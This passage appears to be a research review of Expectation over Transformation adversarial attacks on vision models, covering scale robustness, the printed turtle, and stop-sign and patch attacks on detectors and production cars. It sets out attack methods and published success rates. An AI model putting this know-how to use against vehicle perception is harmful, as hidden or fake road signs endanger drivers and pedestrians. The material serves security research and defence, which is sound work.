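where σ measures the noise in each step's gradient. Averaging n samples divides σ by √n, which turns the second term into σ/√(nK). That term depends only on nK, the total number of passes, so the attacker can spend the same computation on more samples or on more steps. Neural networks are not convex, which makes this a rough guide at best. Sitawarin and colleagues also found that momentum, which carries part of the previous steps' direction into the next one, was important to the success of their attack.

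The trade-off changes if the attacker steps along the sign of the gradient, as many now do. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) gives an algorithm that averages N gradients, takes the sign of the average, steps and clips. The sign of an unbiased gradient estimate is a biased estimate of the true gradient's sign. With one sample per step, the second pixel in the illustration would move up or down by the same amount equally often, making no progress on average. Stepping along the gradient would move it up by 2 or down by 1 times the step length, an average gain of half the step length. With ten samples, the sign of the average matches the true gradient's sign about 83% of the time.

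An attacker using signed steps therefore needs enough samples in each step and cannot rely on extra steps alone to remove the noise. Even so, Sitawarin and colleagues found that signed steps gave much stronger attacks, and used them throughout.

Experiments on other kinds of randomness give some idea of how many samples are enough. *DRIFT* (2025) tested 5, 10 and 20 samples per step against a randomised defence, measuring robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. More samples made the attack stronger at every perturbation budget ε. Going from 5 to 20 samples lowered robust accuracy by about 6 percentage points at ε = 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. The increase from 10 to 20 accounted for only 1 point of the drop at 1/255 but 6 points at 8/255.

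*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that gains tailed off sooner. Using five samples instead of one substantially raised the attack's success rate on every system tested. Using ten added little more and made the runs much longer, because the extra passes did not fit in memory together. Neither experiment used random zooms, so they don't establish how many samples this problem needs, but they suggest that the right n depends on the budget and on how much the views disagree. They also suggest that an attack with too few samples can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

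*Improving the Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (2021) tries to avoid sampling many transformed images, which it describes as feasible but inefficient. Instead, it approximates their gradients from the gradient at the original image. This requires assuming, among other things, that the gradient changes smoothly as the image changes.

### The public tutorial

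Athalye's step-by-step guide gives working code for EOT with rotation instead of rescaling. Rotation, like rescaling, computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, so the algorithm is the same, and replacing the line that rotates the image with one that zooms would give the scale version.

He rotated the guacamole image, which had been optimised for one view, by 22.5 degrees, and the attack stopped working. He then optimised a new image over random angles of up to 45 degrees in either direction, with ten angles per step. He raised the budget from 2/255 to 8/255, the number of steps from 100 to 300 and the step-length setting from 0.1 to 0.2. The new run needed 3,000 passes through the network, compared with 100 for the single view.

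The table gives some of the losses he printed. For the rotation run, each loss is the average over the ten angles drawn at that step.

| Step | Loss, one view (ε = 2/255) | Average loss, angles within 45° (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.189 | – |
| 20 | 0.580 | – |
| 30 | 0.032 | – |
| 50 | 0.0160 | 0.0804 |
| 100 | 0.0089 | 0.0270 |
| 150 | – | 0.0077 |
| 200 | – | 0.0035 |
| 250 | – | 0.0066 |
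| 300 | – | 0.0023 |

At step 100, the loss over many angles was still three times the loss for one view, despite the larger budget. It ended lower after 300 steps, but the many-angle run had four times the budget and three times the steps, so its lower loss doesn't mean that many angles are easier to attack than one.

The loss rose between steps 200 and 250. This could be sampling noise, because each figure comes from a different set of ten angles, or a step may have overshot. An attacker can check whether the run is still improving by testing the image on a larger, separate set of views.

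The last average loss, 0.0023, was taken over ten angles. Losses cannot be negative, so no single angle could have a loss above 0.023, which means the target's probability was at least 97.7% at all ten. If the average over the whole range were also 0.0023, the probability could fall below one half at no more than about 0.3% of angles. Ten angles are too few to establish that, and Athalye went on to test the finished image at 301 evenly spaced angles.

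### Replacing the budget with a penalty

In the version published at ICML, Athalye and colleagues control the difference in what the classifier receives, rather than limiting the change to each pixel of x′, the image the attacker edits. They measure the distance between t(x′) and t(x), the altered and original images after the same transformation, and average it over T. The distinction matters most when x is a colour pattern wrapped around a solid object, because changes to parts of the pattern hidden from every camera should not add to the distance.

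They first write this as a limit on the average distance. Enforcing it exactly would require a complicated projection after every step, so they subtract a penalty from the objective instead, as earlier researchers had done for single-view attacks:

maximise E over t ~ T of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

LAB encodes colour so that equal distances correspond roughly to equal differences to the human eye. The double bars with the subscript 2 denote straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The number λ sets how heavily the objective penalises visible change. If an alteration raises the average log-probability by 0.1 and the average colour distance by 1, it is worth making only when λ is below 0.1. The attacker estimates both terms from the same sampled transformations and still clips pixel values to between 0 and 1.

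A fixed budget gives the attacker no reason to make the perturbation smaller than the budget allows. With a penalty on visible change, further changes to the image gain less as the target's probability approaches 100%, because its logarithm cannot rise above zero. Past some point, the optimiser improves the objective more by making the perturbation less visible.

The penalty, however, sets no firm limit on how much any pixel can change. A few large changes may remain if they raise the target's probability enough. The attacker learns how visible the result is only after the run, so choosing λ takes some trial and error. Athalye and colleagues used a single value for flat images and tested four for each combination of solid object and target. They acknowledge that the perturbations in some finished examples are noticeable, though a person can still identify the original object. A success rate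 from this version also cannot be compared directly with one from an attack at a stated ε.

### When the optimisation fails

Athalye and colleagues name two ways EOT can fail. One is a perturbation budget that is too small, which can make any adversarial attack fail. In the four-pixel illustration, no perturbation works at both sizes when ε is 0.04, so running the optimisation for longer doesn't help.

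The other is a transformation distribution that is too wide. Their example is a transformation that sets every pixel to a random value between 0 and 1, so the classifier receives pure noise whatever the attacker does. In the notation Ax + b, the matrix A is zero, so the gradient is zero and no budget is large enough.

A distribution can also be too wide without destroying any information. Suppose the four-pixel image may appear either as it is or as a photographic negative, which replaces each value x with 1 − x. The weights add up to zero, so if an image scores +0.1, its negative scores −0.1. No image can score above zero in both forms, so the attacker fails at any budget even though the distribution has only two members. Success depends on whether the views require conflicting changes to the same pixels, which the number of views doesn't reliably indicate.

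Most realistic distributions lie between these extremes, where widening T makes the attack harder but not impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that a larger distribution generally requires a larger perturbation. For example, resisting rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller perturbation than resisting rotation, shifting and rescaling together.

The attacker must therefore choose a range wide enough to cover the views in which the image will be seen, without using the budget on other views. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, tested this choice with adversarial patches, which are conspicuous printed patterns stuck onto an object. They placed the patches in computer reconstructions of real scenes and moved the virtual camera.

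Patches optimised for one view almost never worked from other views. Training with scales from 0.95 to 1.05 and rotations within 5 degrees helped only slightly, while scales from 0.7 to 1.25 and rotations within 20 degrees helped a great deal. Widening the ranges to scales from 0.6 to 1.4 and rotations within 30 degrees brought no consistent further improvement, even with twice as many views per step. The number of views per step rose with the range, from 4 to 8 to 16, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

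The kind of transformation mattered as well as the range. In the same tests, patches trained only on geometric changes (scale, rotation, shift, crop and perspective) did nearly as well as those trained on the full mixture when the viewing angle varied, though the full mixture worked better when the distance varied. Patches trained only on blur, noise and compression hardly worked.

An attacker can also adjust the probabilities within T. *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (2025) uses EOT defensively, altering a person's photograph so that face-swapping software handles it badly. It replaces the usual uniform distribution with one that a second model learns for each photograph. For rescaling, this would mean drawing some sizes more often than others.

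## How well does the altered image hold up across scales?

In his July 2017 post, Athalye reported that a single altered picture of a cat was adversarial at every scale he wanted, even though he changed only the pixels showing the cat. He gives no range of zooms, perturbation budget or success rate in the text. The post is evidence that such an image can exist, but not of how reliably the method produces one.

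Measuring reliability requires testing at zooms that the attacker did not use. An image optimised only for zooms of 1×, 2×, 3×, 4× and 5× could overfit to those five and fail at 2.5×, and a test at the same five zooms would not reveal the failure.

### A thousand photographs

The ICML paper reports a much larger test. Athalye and colleagues took the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, chose a random target class for each, and optimised each image with EOT. They then applied 1,000 new random transformations to every image, for a million views in total.

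Their measure was adversariality, the share of transformed views that the classifier assigns to the target class:

adversariality = E over t ~ T of [ C(t(x′), y_t) ]

where C is 1 if the most probable label is the target y_t, and 0 otherwise. A view counts as a success whether the target's probability is 45% or 99%, as long as no other label has more. An attacker can't usefully follow the gradient of this quantity, because a tiny change to the image nearly always leaves the label as it was and the gradient is zero. EOT therefore optimises the average log-probability, and adversariality serves to score the finished image.

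Each transformation combined several changes, with each setting drawn uniformly from its range:

- rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4
- rotation of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction
- lightening or darkening by up to 0.05
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1
- any shift that kept the image within bounds

The table gives the mean over the 1,000 images, with the standard deviation in brackets.

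| Images | Views given the correct label | Views given the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% (36.4) | 0.01% (0.3) |
| Altered | 0.9% (2.0) | 96.4% (4.4) |

The other 2.7% of altered views got a third label, neither the target nor the correct one. The transformations alone also lower accuracy somewhat. Inception v3 is normally 78.0% accurate on ImageNet, about 8 points higher than on the transformed originals, though the two figures come from different sets of images.

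The standard deviation of 4.4 points mostly reflects real differences between images, because with 1,000 views per image, sampling error alone would produce a spread of only about 0.6 points. A mean of 96.4% with this spread implies that at most a tenth of the images had an adversariality below about 83%. This is good evidence that EOT works on ordinary photographs and arbitrary targets, beyond the single cat image.

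The 96.4% result is weaker evidence about scale, because the largest view in this test was only about 1.6 times the size of the smallest. The test also combined rescaling with the other changes, and the paper gives no separate figure for rescaling. So the result isn't an estimate of how often an attack would succeed over a much wider range of zooms.

The optimisation used a colour penalty instead of a fixed budget ε. The altered images differed from the originals by an average of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per pixel in the LAB colour space, which doesn't convert into an ε. The test views came from the same distribution used in the optimisation, and the authors state that EOT guarantees nothing outside that distribution.

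### What a high average can hide

An adversariality of 96.4% means that 3.6% of views miss the target, but the average doesn't show whether those views are scattered across scales or clustered together. Scattered misses might each come from an unlucky mixture of noise and rotation. If the misses were clustered, they could fill a band 0.018 wide, which is 3.6% of the 0.5 range of rescaling factors. An image could therefore miss the target at every zoom from 0.900 to 0.918, succeed everywhere else, and still score 96.4%. If a camera stopped at a distance within that band, every frame would miss the target.

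*Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures success separately at different scales, but against image editors rather than classifiers. The perturbation protects a personal photograph by making AI software edit it badly. The editor first shrinks the photograph by a factor s that its owner doesn't know, so the owner has the same problem as an attacker who doesn't know the zoom.

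The test used photographs of about 11 megapixels, perturbed with a budget of 4/255. The editor FLUX.2-klein 4B edited both the protected and the clean version of each photograph. The table shows the LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, between the two edits, averaged over 160 photographs and two editing instructions. Higher numbers mean better protection. The methods in the three rows use the same objective but handle scale differently.

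| How the perturbation was computed | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 | s = 6 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At one size, about 1 megapixel | 0.211 | 0.185 | 0.148 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| EOT over random scales | 0.473 | 0.494 | 0.518 | 0.502 | 0.382 |
| Extra steps on the weakest scale | 0.463 | 0.487 | 0.514 | 0.515 | 0.466 |

EOT was far better than optimising at one size, but its protection fell by about a quarter between s = 6 and s = 8. Guo and colleagues attribute this drop to averaging across scales. A scale in the middle of the range shares useful patterns with neighbours on both sides, so improving it raises the average more than improving a scale at the end, which has neighbours on only one side.

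Their alternative uses a small grid of sizes (six for a 12-megapixel photograph) and more often picks the one where the perturbation is currently weakest. They randomly shift each size by up to about 10% so that the perturbation doesn't overfit the grid. This beat EOT by only 3% on average over the five scales, but by 21% when each method was measured at its worst scale.

Some of the drop at s = 8 probably came instead from testing EOT slightly outside the range of scales it was optimised over. That range depends on the size of the photograph, and for a typical one in the test it ended a little below s = 7. Choosing the weakest scale doesn't seem to matter much. In a smaller test on 40 photographs, picking the sizes almost uniformly gave a worst case of 0.406, against 0.398 for the default version and 0.360 for EOT. Most of the gain apparently came from giving the ends of the range as much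 weight as the middle.

### Why a wider range takes a larger perturbation

Athalye and colleagues observed that a wider distribution generally needs a larger perturbation, but they didn't publish a curve relating the two. Guo and colleagues offer an explanation based on spatial frequency, which is how quickly a pattern alternates between light and dark across the image.

Shrinking an image by a factor s removes patterns too fine for the new pixel grid and makes the remaining ones s times finer, measured in pixels. A network responds strongly only to some band of frequencies. A pattern that falls in this band at s = 2 may be too fine to survive at s = 8, so a coarser pattern is needed there. To work at both scales, the perturbation must contain both patterns within a single limit on its size.

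Suppose the largest scale in the range is S times the smallest. For each scale, take the squared effect of the perturbation as a share of the largest squared effect possible at that scale with the same budget. In their simplified model, this share at the weakest scale is at most

C / ln S

where C depends on the width and shape of the band to which the network responds. The limit only matters once ln S is larger than C, since a share can't exceed 1 anyway.

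The model is linear, so doubling the perturbation doubles its effect and quadruples the squared effect. Widening the range of scales from twofold to fourfold doubles ln S, which halves the limit on the squared effect. Restoring the old limit takes a perturbation √2, or about 1.4, times as large. Going from fourfold to sixteenfold requires another factor of 1.4. If this is roughly right, each further doubling of the range requires a smaller increase in the perturbation than the last.

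The limit assumes that the network's response depends only on a pattern's frequency. It concerns how far the perturbation moves an editor's internal code for the photograph, not whether a classifier picks a chosen label.

Guo and colleagues also varied the budget while keeping the range fixed, testing 40 photographs at s = 2, 4 and 8. The table gives the protection at the worst of the three scales.

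| Budget | EOT | Extra steps on the weakest scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.266 | 0.336 |
| 4/255 | 0.360 | 0.398 |
| 6/255 | 0.408 | 0.430 |
| 8/255 | 0.441 | 0.455 |

A larger budget made the altered image more effective at its weakest scale, though each further increase helped less. The choice between the two methods also mattered less as the budget grew. These experiments did not test the logarithmic rule, which would require varying the range of scales as well.

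A "larger" adversarial patch can be one that covers more area, rather than one that changes each pixel more. Yuan and Zhang rendered patches in 59 reconstructed scenes and tested them on the widely used classifiers ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. Targeted attacks worked best near the distance at which the patch was optimised. Zooming out weakened them because the patch covered fewer pixels. Zooming in helped until the gain levelled off or the frame cut off the surroundings. Bigger patches generally succeeded more often, but every size tested worked less well outside a favourable range of distances. Penalising the size of the pixel changes barely narrowed that range.

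### Does a higher resolution help the attacker?

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on images shrunk to 64, 128, 256 or 400 pixels wide, using the same images at every size. The tasks were to recognise vegetable seeds, recognise dishes of food, and identify which AI generator had made an image. The networks covered four architectures, each tested with no defence, JPEG compression, denoising and adversarial training (training on attacked images).

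One measure of a network's robustness is the smallest mean squared change that lets 90% of attacks on it succeed. For the most robust network at each image size, this fell by a factor of about 6 for food images and more than 20 for AI-generated images as the width rose from 64 to 400 pixels. In the food task, the typical change per pixel value fell from about 4.5/255 to 1.9/255. Targeted attacks needed larger changes than untargeted ones, but they also became easier at higher resolution.

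Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked and tested each network at a single size, so these results don't show that high-resolution perturbations survive rescaling. The extra pixels may help only until software shrinks the image. In Guo and colleagues' model, shrinking by a factor s leaves 1/s² of the energy of a noise-like perturbation. When they computed a perturbation at full resolution on 2-megapixel photographs, its effect on the edit fell from 0.157 with no shrinking to 0.077 at s = 2 and 0.044 at s = 3.

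Attacks on recent detectors of AI-generated images show a similar weakness. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for such detectors, uses perturbations of up to 16/255 that were not optimised to withstand transformations. When the attacked images were downscaled to 64 by 64 pixels, the success rate was between 3.2% and 60.9%, depending on the detector. Shrinking an image that far also removes most of its content, so the drop in success isn't due to the perturbation alone. *RAID* suggests using EOT to make the attacks hold up better, but predicts that the resulting images would transfer less well to detectors the attacker had not used.

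## Does the method work on real objects seen through a camera?

A camera sees the same surface of a flat picture from almost every angle, but turning a solid object, such as a toy turtle, hides one part of its surface and reveals another. Rescaling or rotating a photograph cannot reproduce this change, so Athalye and colleagues made a 3D renderer part of the transformation. The attacker edits the object's texture, the flat colour pattern that wraps around its surface. Each transformation drawn from the distribution then renders the object with that texture in a random pose.

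### Passing gradients through a renderer

Rendering involves perspective, curved surfaces and parts that hide other parts, so it looks hard to differentiate. But all of that only determines where each point of the surface appears in the picture. With the pose, lighting and background fixed, each pixel of the picture either shows the background or is a weighted sum of a few texture pixels. The picture is therefore

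t(x) = Mx + b

where x is the texture, M holds the weights, and b holds whatever doesn't depend on the texture, such as the background. If g is the gradient with respect to the picture, the gradient with respect to the texture is Mᵀg, just as for a flat image. Texture pixels on the far side of the turtle have only zeros in M, so they get no gradient from that pose.

A standard renderer already computes which point of the texture appears at each pixel. Athalye and colleagues modified one to output this information and built M and b from it, instead of differentiating the renderer. M changes with the pose, so each new pose requires another rendering. For this reason, they reused many poses from one optimisation step to the next.

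In simulation, they sampled any rotation, a plain background, a small shift and a camera distance between 2.5 and 3.0 units. For objects they planned to print, they added camera noise and lighting that could halve or double the brightness. They also added colour errors, because their 3D printer's colours were inaccurate and varied between prints. Red, green and blue could each be multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 and shifted by up to 0.15. These changes all fit the same formula. For example, doubling the brightness doubles M and b, while camera noise only adds to b.

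This coarse model of the printer probably made the perturbation more visible. Athalye and colleagues predicted that a more accurate printer or a finer model of its colours would have let them use a smaller perturbation.

### The turtle and the baseball

A simulated test of the method used ten objects, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 random target classes for each. Each of the 200 pairs of object and target was rendered in 100 new random poses. Inception v3 gave the target label to 83.4% of these views on average and the correct label to 1.1%. Without the perturbation, it labelled 68.8% of views correctly.

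The average, 83.4%, was 13 points lower than for flat images. The standard deviation across pairs was 21.7 points, against 4.4 for flat images, because most pairs did well and a minority did badly. Athalye and colleagues tried four settings of the visibility penalty, looking for one that reached 90% on a separate set of 100 poses. The lower average suggests that some pairs never reached 90%. The colour change per pixel was about a hundred times larger than for flat images.

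They then printed a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each. Inception v3 labelled the photographs as follows.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close in meaning to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle, or "coffee" and "bakery" for the baseball.

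Athalye and colleagues chose the viewpoints by walking around the objects and varying the height. They decline to call the viewpoints random because they did not draw them from a stated distribution. The 82% therefore describes only those 100 photographs, and the usual margin of error for a random sample doesn't apply. Two objects are also too few to show how a typical print would perform, especially when their results differ by 23 points.

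The experiment is much better evidence about angle than about distance. The optimisation covered every rotation, but the furthest camera was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. By comparison, a stop sign appears ten times as wide to a car's camera from 4 m as it does from 40 m.

### Why a detector is harder to fool

Inception v3 only had to name the object in front of the camera. A self-driving car needs a detector, which also has to locate a sign in a street scene by drawing a box around it. In October 2017, Lu and colleagues argued that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object.

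Lu and colleagues tested two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on images and videos of altered stop signs that Ivan Evtimov and colleagues had published earlier that year. Evtimov's group had covered signs with posters or stickers and reported that two road-sign classifiers misread them from a range of distances and angles. YOLO and Faster R-CNN found every altered sign in the still images, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Both had more trouble with small signs, and YOLO lost them sooner. Lu and colleagues gave no counts and said the effects were too strong to need significance tests.

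They thought that cropping explained the difference. Evtimov's group had cropped each picture to the sign and resized the crop to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. If the crop fits closely, a sign 5 m away and a sign 20 m away fill the same square and differ only in detail. The crop may therefore have removed most of the variation that the attack was supposed to survive. A detector's boxes fit loosely and move about, so the pattern has to work at many positions and sizes within the box. The detector also processes the sign's surroundings, which can help identify it.

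Lu and colleagues also raised a theoretical puzzle. If a sign fools a network as its scale and two viewing angles vary, the network must misread a three-dimensional family of pictures, and it is unclear why its mistakes would persist as the camera moves. Training on many views of each object might explain this, but they thought it more likely that the crop had removed the variation. EOT suggests another explanation, that the attacker searches for the rare pattern that the network misreads across camera positions. The printed turtle shows that such a search can succeed against a classifier.

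The October test used signs that Evtimov's group had designed to fool classifiers, so it couldn't show how a detector would respond to a sign designed to fool detectors.

### Stop signs designed to fool detectors

Two groups published such signs in 2018. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN. This detector first proposes many overlapping boxes and then classifies the contents of each, so the attack has to mislead the classifier in every box that covers the sign. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over the proposed boxes as well as over random backgrounds and transformations:

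minimise E over backgrounds and t of [ average over boxes of the loss for the target class ] + c · ‖x′ − x‖²

A smaller c allows a more visible change. The detector discards some boxes by a rule that has no useful gradient, so at each step Chen and colleagues ran the detector's first stage, treated the surviving boxes as fixed, and computed the gradient through the second stage only. They changed the sign's red area and left the white letters alone so that people could still read the sign.

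Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, tried to make YOLO v2 miss the stop sign altogether. YOLO v2 predicts 1,805 boxes per image, five for each of 361 cells, and the attack lowers the highest stop-sign probability among these boxes. In early trials, the perturbation failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so Eykholt and colleagues placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, because pixelated patterns worked less well as the camera moved away. This fits the view of Lu's group in July 2017 that a distant camera loses fine texture.

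The experiments differed in ways that affect how far the results can be compared.

| | Chen and colleagues | Eykholt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detector attacked | Faster R-CNN | YOLO v2 |
| Aim | A chosen wrong label, or any error | No stop sign detected |
| Distances | 1.5 to 12 m in photographs, from about 60 m in video | From 9 m in video |
| Angles | 0° to 60° in photographs | Those that arose during the approach |
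| Alteration | The whole red area, conspicuous | A full poster or two stickers, visible |

Chen and colleagues took 15 indoor photographs of each sign. The detector labelled their strongest "person" sign as a person in 13 of them and as a stop sign in only one, the one taken at 60 degrees. All three of the strong signs failed at that angle, which Chen and colleagues attributed to leaving changes of viewing angle out of the optimisation. A fainter version of the "person" sign worked in only 2 photographs.

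For the outdoor test, they drove towards the strong signs at 5 to 15 mph in a car park, filming from the dashboard.

| Intended label | Frames | Intended label given | Stop sign detected | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 | 1 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 | 0 | 284 |
| Any wrong label | 367 | 6 (as "bird") | 0 | 361 |

An ordinary stop sign stood beside each altered one, and the detector found it in every frame, so distance and camera quality cannot explain why the detector missed altered signs. The July 2017 experiment lacked this control at 1.5 m, where YOLO missed most clean signs too. However, there was only one recording of each sign, and the car moved slowly.

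Eykholt and colleagues measured the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. They also ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the optimisation.

| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Laboratory | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Laboratory | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

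The paper gives no matching figures for an unaltered sign, so some of the misses may be ordinary errors. The attack tended to fail at long distances, at sharp angles and in poor light, when the camera picked up only the sign's shape, colour and lettering. The stickers also worked poorly when the sign was partly out of view.

The October 2017 claim that no physical object had fooled a detector was therefore out of date within months. But the signs that fooled detectors were visibly altered. Chen and colleagues call their changes "overt" and expect people would probably notice them, though a driver would still read the sign as a stop sign.

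### How far away do recent attacks work?

EOT is still the common way to prepare a physical attack for changes in viewpoint, distance and lighting, according to *AdvScene*. Most newer experiments use patches, and they differ widely in what they count as a long distance. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested patches worn by volunteers at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, and treated 1.5 m as far range for a surveillance camera. The patches worked better at 1 to 1.5 m than at 0.5 m, but results over such a short range are weak evidence of how well the patches would work against a camera across a street.

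Attacks usually weaken over longer ranges. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) filmed a printed patch with a phone and measured average precision, a standard score that rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The score under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 m. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) put patches around the edges of traffic signs and also found that success fell with distance, though its signs were A4 prints, which are much smaller than real signs.

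Distance can make an attack look more effective than it is, because detectors are worse at recognising distant objects even without an attack. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) separated the effect of the patch from that of distance by photographing life-like cut-outs of people with a trained patch, a random patch or no patch. As the camera moved away, the detector's confidence fell for every cut-out, and the trained patches made less difference. Patches built from superpixels, which are clusters of neighbouring pixels, worked better than an older pixel-by-pixel design at most of the distances.

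*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports success over a much longer approach. A pedestrian wore an A4 patch while a car carrying a phone camera approached from 20 m at about 7 km/h. The detector reliably found the pedestrian when they wore a blank sheet of paper but failed completely when they wore the patch. At 20 m, the sheet would be only about ten pixels wide in the video, assuming the camera's view is about 65 degrees across. Little of the pattern would probably survive at that size, so the result is easier to believe for the later part of the approach.

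*CDUPatch* (2025), which attacks detectors that use visible and infrared images of vehicles, reports a working range of 10 to 100 m and success from all sides. The distance range gives a tenfold change of scale, far more than the 1.2-fold range used for the turtle. Moving the camera closer than 10 m can also defeat the attack. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes attacks on aerial cameras as harder than those at ground level, partly because the distances and changes of scale are large.

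Distance in metres is a poor way to compare these studies, because a large patch far away can cover as many pixels as a small one nearby. For example, an A4 sheet at 1.5 m looks about as wide as a full-sized stop sign at 5 m. The ratio of the furthest distance to the nearest is a better measure of how much the scale varied, provided the detector can find the unaltered object across that whole range.

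### From missed frames to missed stops

A car only needs to recognise a stop sign in time to brake, not in every frame. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether well-known attacks would make a simulated car run a stop sign. They printed full-sized altered signs, filmed them from a car's usual path at distances from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found the signs in each distance range. They fed those detection rates into a driving simulator with object-tracking, planning and control software.

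The most effective attack, on YOLO v2, had a success rate of 71.2% when measured on the detector alone. But none of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The attacks were weak before the car reached its minimum braking distance, so the tracking software had always registered the sign by then.

The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It is the average miss rate over nine stretches of road, and YOLO v2 almost always missed the clean sign in the five stretches beyond 20 m. The clean sign's average miss rate, calculated the same way from the paper's table, is 66.4%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

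| Distance | Clean sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| Over 25 m | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues attributed the earlier attacks' shortcomings to designers who had optimised over a mix of sign sizes that didn't match what a moving car's camera records, and who had ignored how the car tracks objects and brakes. In EOT, the mix of sizes is the transformation distribution, and it is easy to get wrong. A car approaching a sign at constant speed from 45 m to 4 m spends half its time beyond 24.5 m, where the sign appears less than twice as large as it did at 45 m. If the attacker draws sizes uniformly between the smallest and the largest, only about 8% of the samples represent that half of the approach.

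The redesigned attack, SysAdv, raised the violation rate by around 70%, presumably in percentage points, since the earlier attacks caused no violations. The earlier attacks therefore failed because they were poorly matched to driving, rather than because a car's software makes attacks harmless.

Distance still limits SysAdv. *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a defence for detectors, tested a printed SysAdv patch on a stop sign as a car approached from 20 m. The patch had no effect early in the approach. Detecting the sign that early may give the car enough time to stop, depending on its speed.

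Other simulations have produced violations with older attacks. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), altered signs based on several earlier designs delayed automatic braking, and the car drove past the sign. The two studies used different simulators and signs, so their disagreement suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how the simulated car turns detections into braking. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for testing on physical vehicles with the whole control loop running. It also cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. Attacks on other camera systems can therefore change a car's behaviour even when attacks on detectors do not.

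### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, and reported that its altered signs consistently fooled a car in real driving. Testing one car can't show how common the weakness is. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025.

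Researchers borrowed or rented four recent cars from best-selling brands and used them to test three published methods for hiding stop signs and speed limit signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised the alterations against two public detectors and hoped the effect would carry over to the cars. They tested 30 combinations of method, detector, car and sign, running each three times.

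In 28 cases the car displayed the sign correctly every time. In the other two, which involved two published attacks on the same car's stop-sign function, it missed the sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over between research models. The low average understates the risk for the one car that failed. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to all four manufacturers.

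The cars drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, so the results are little evidence of what would happen at normal speeds or in bad weather. Three runs is also a small number, although earlier tests on commercial cars used only one.

The researchers found that some cars store the signs they detect, which makes signs harder to hide. They showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, and waited for up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the cars still had the sign in memory. If a car stores whatever it detects, an attacker trying to hide a sign must succeed throughout the approach, but the car needs to detect a false sign only once for that attack to work.

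Suppose the approach contains m moments at which the system could memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p. Treating the moments as independent,

chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, the chances are about 3% and 97%. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both attacks.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to attacks with full access to the detector. Eykholt's group had extended one of these, RP2, to detectors, and SIB and FTE are later attacks by other groups. For each attack, the table gives the share of frames in which the sign was hidden, then the estimated chance that it stays hidden throughout the approach.

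| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
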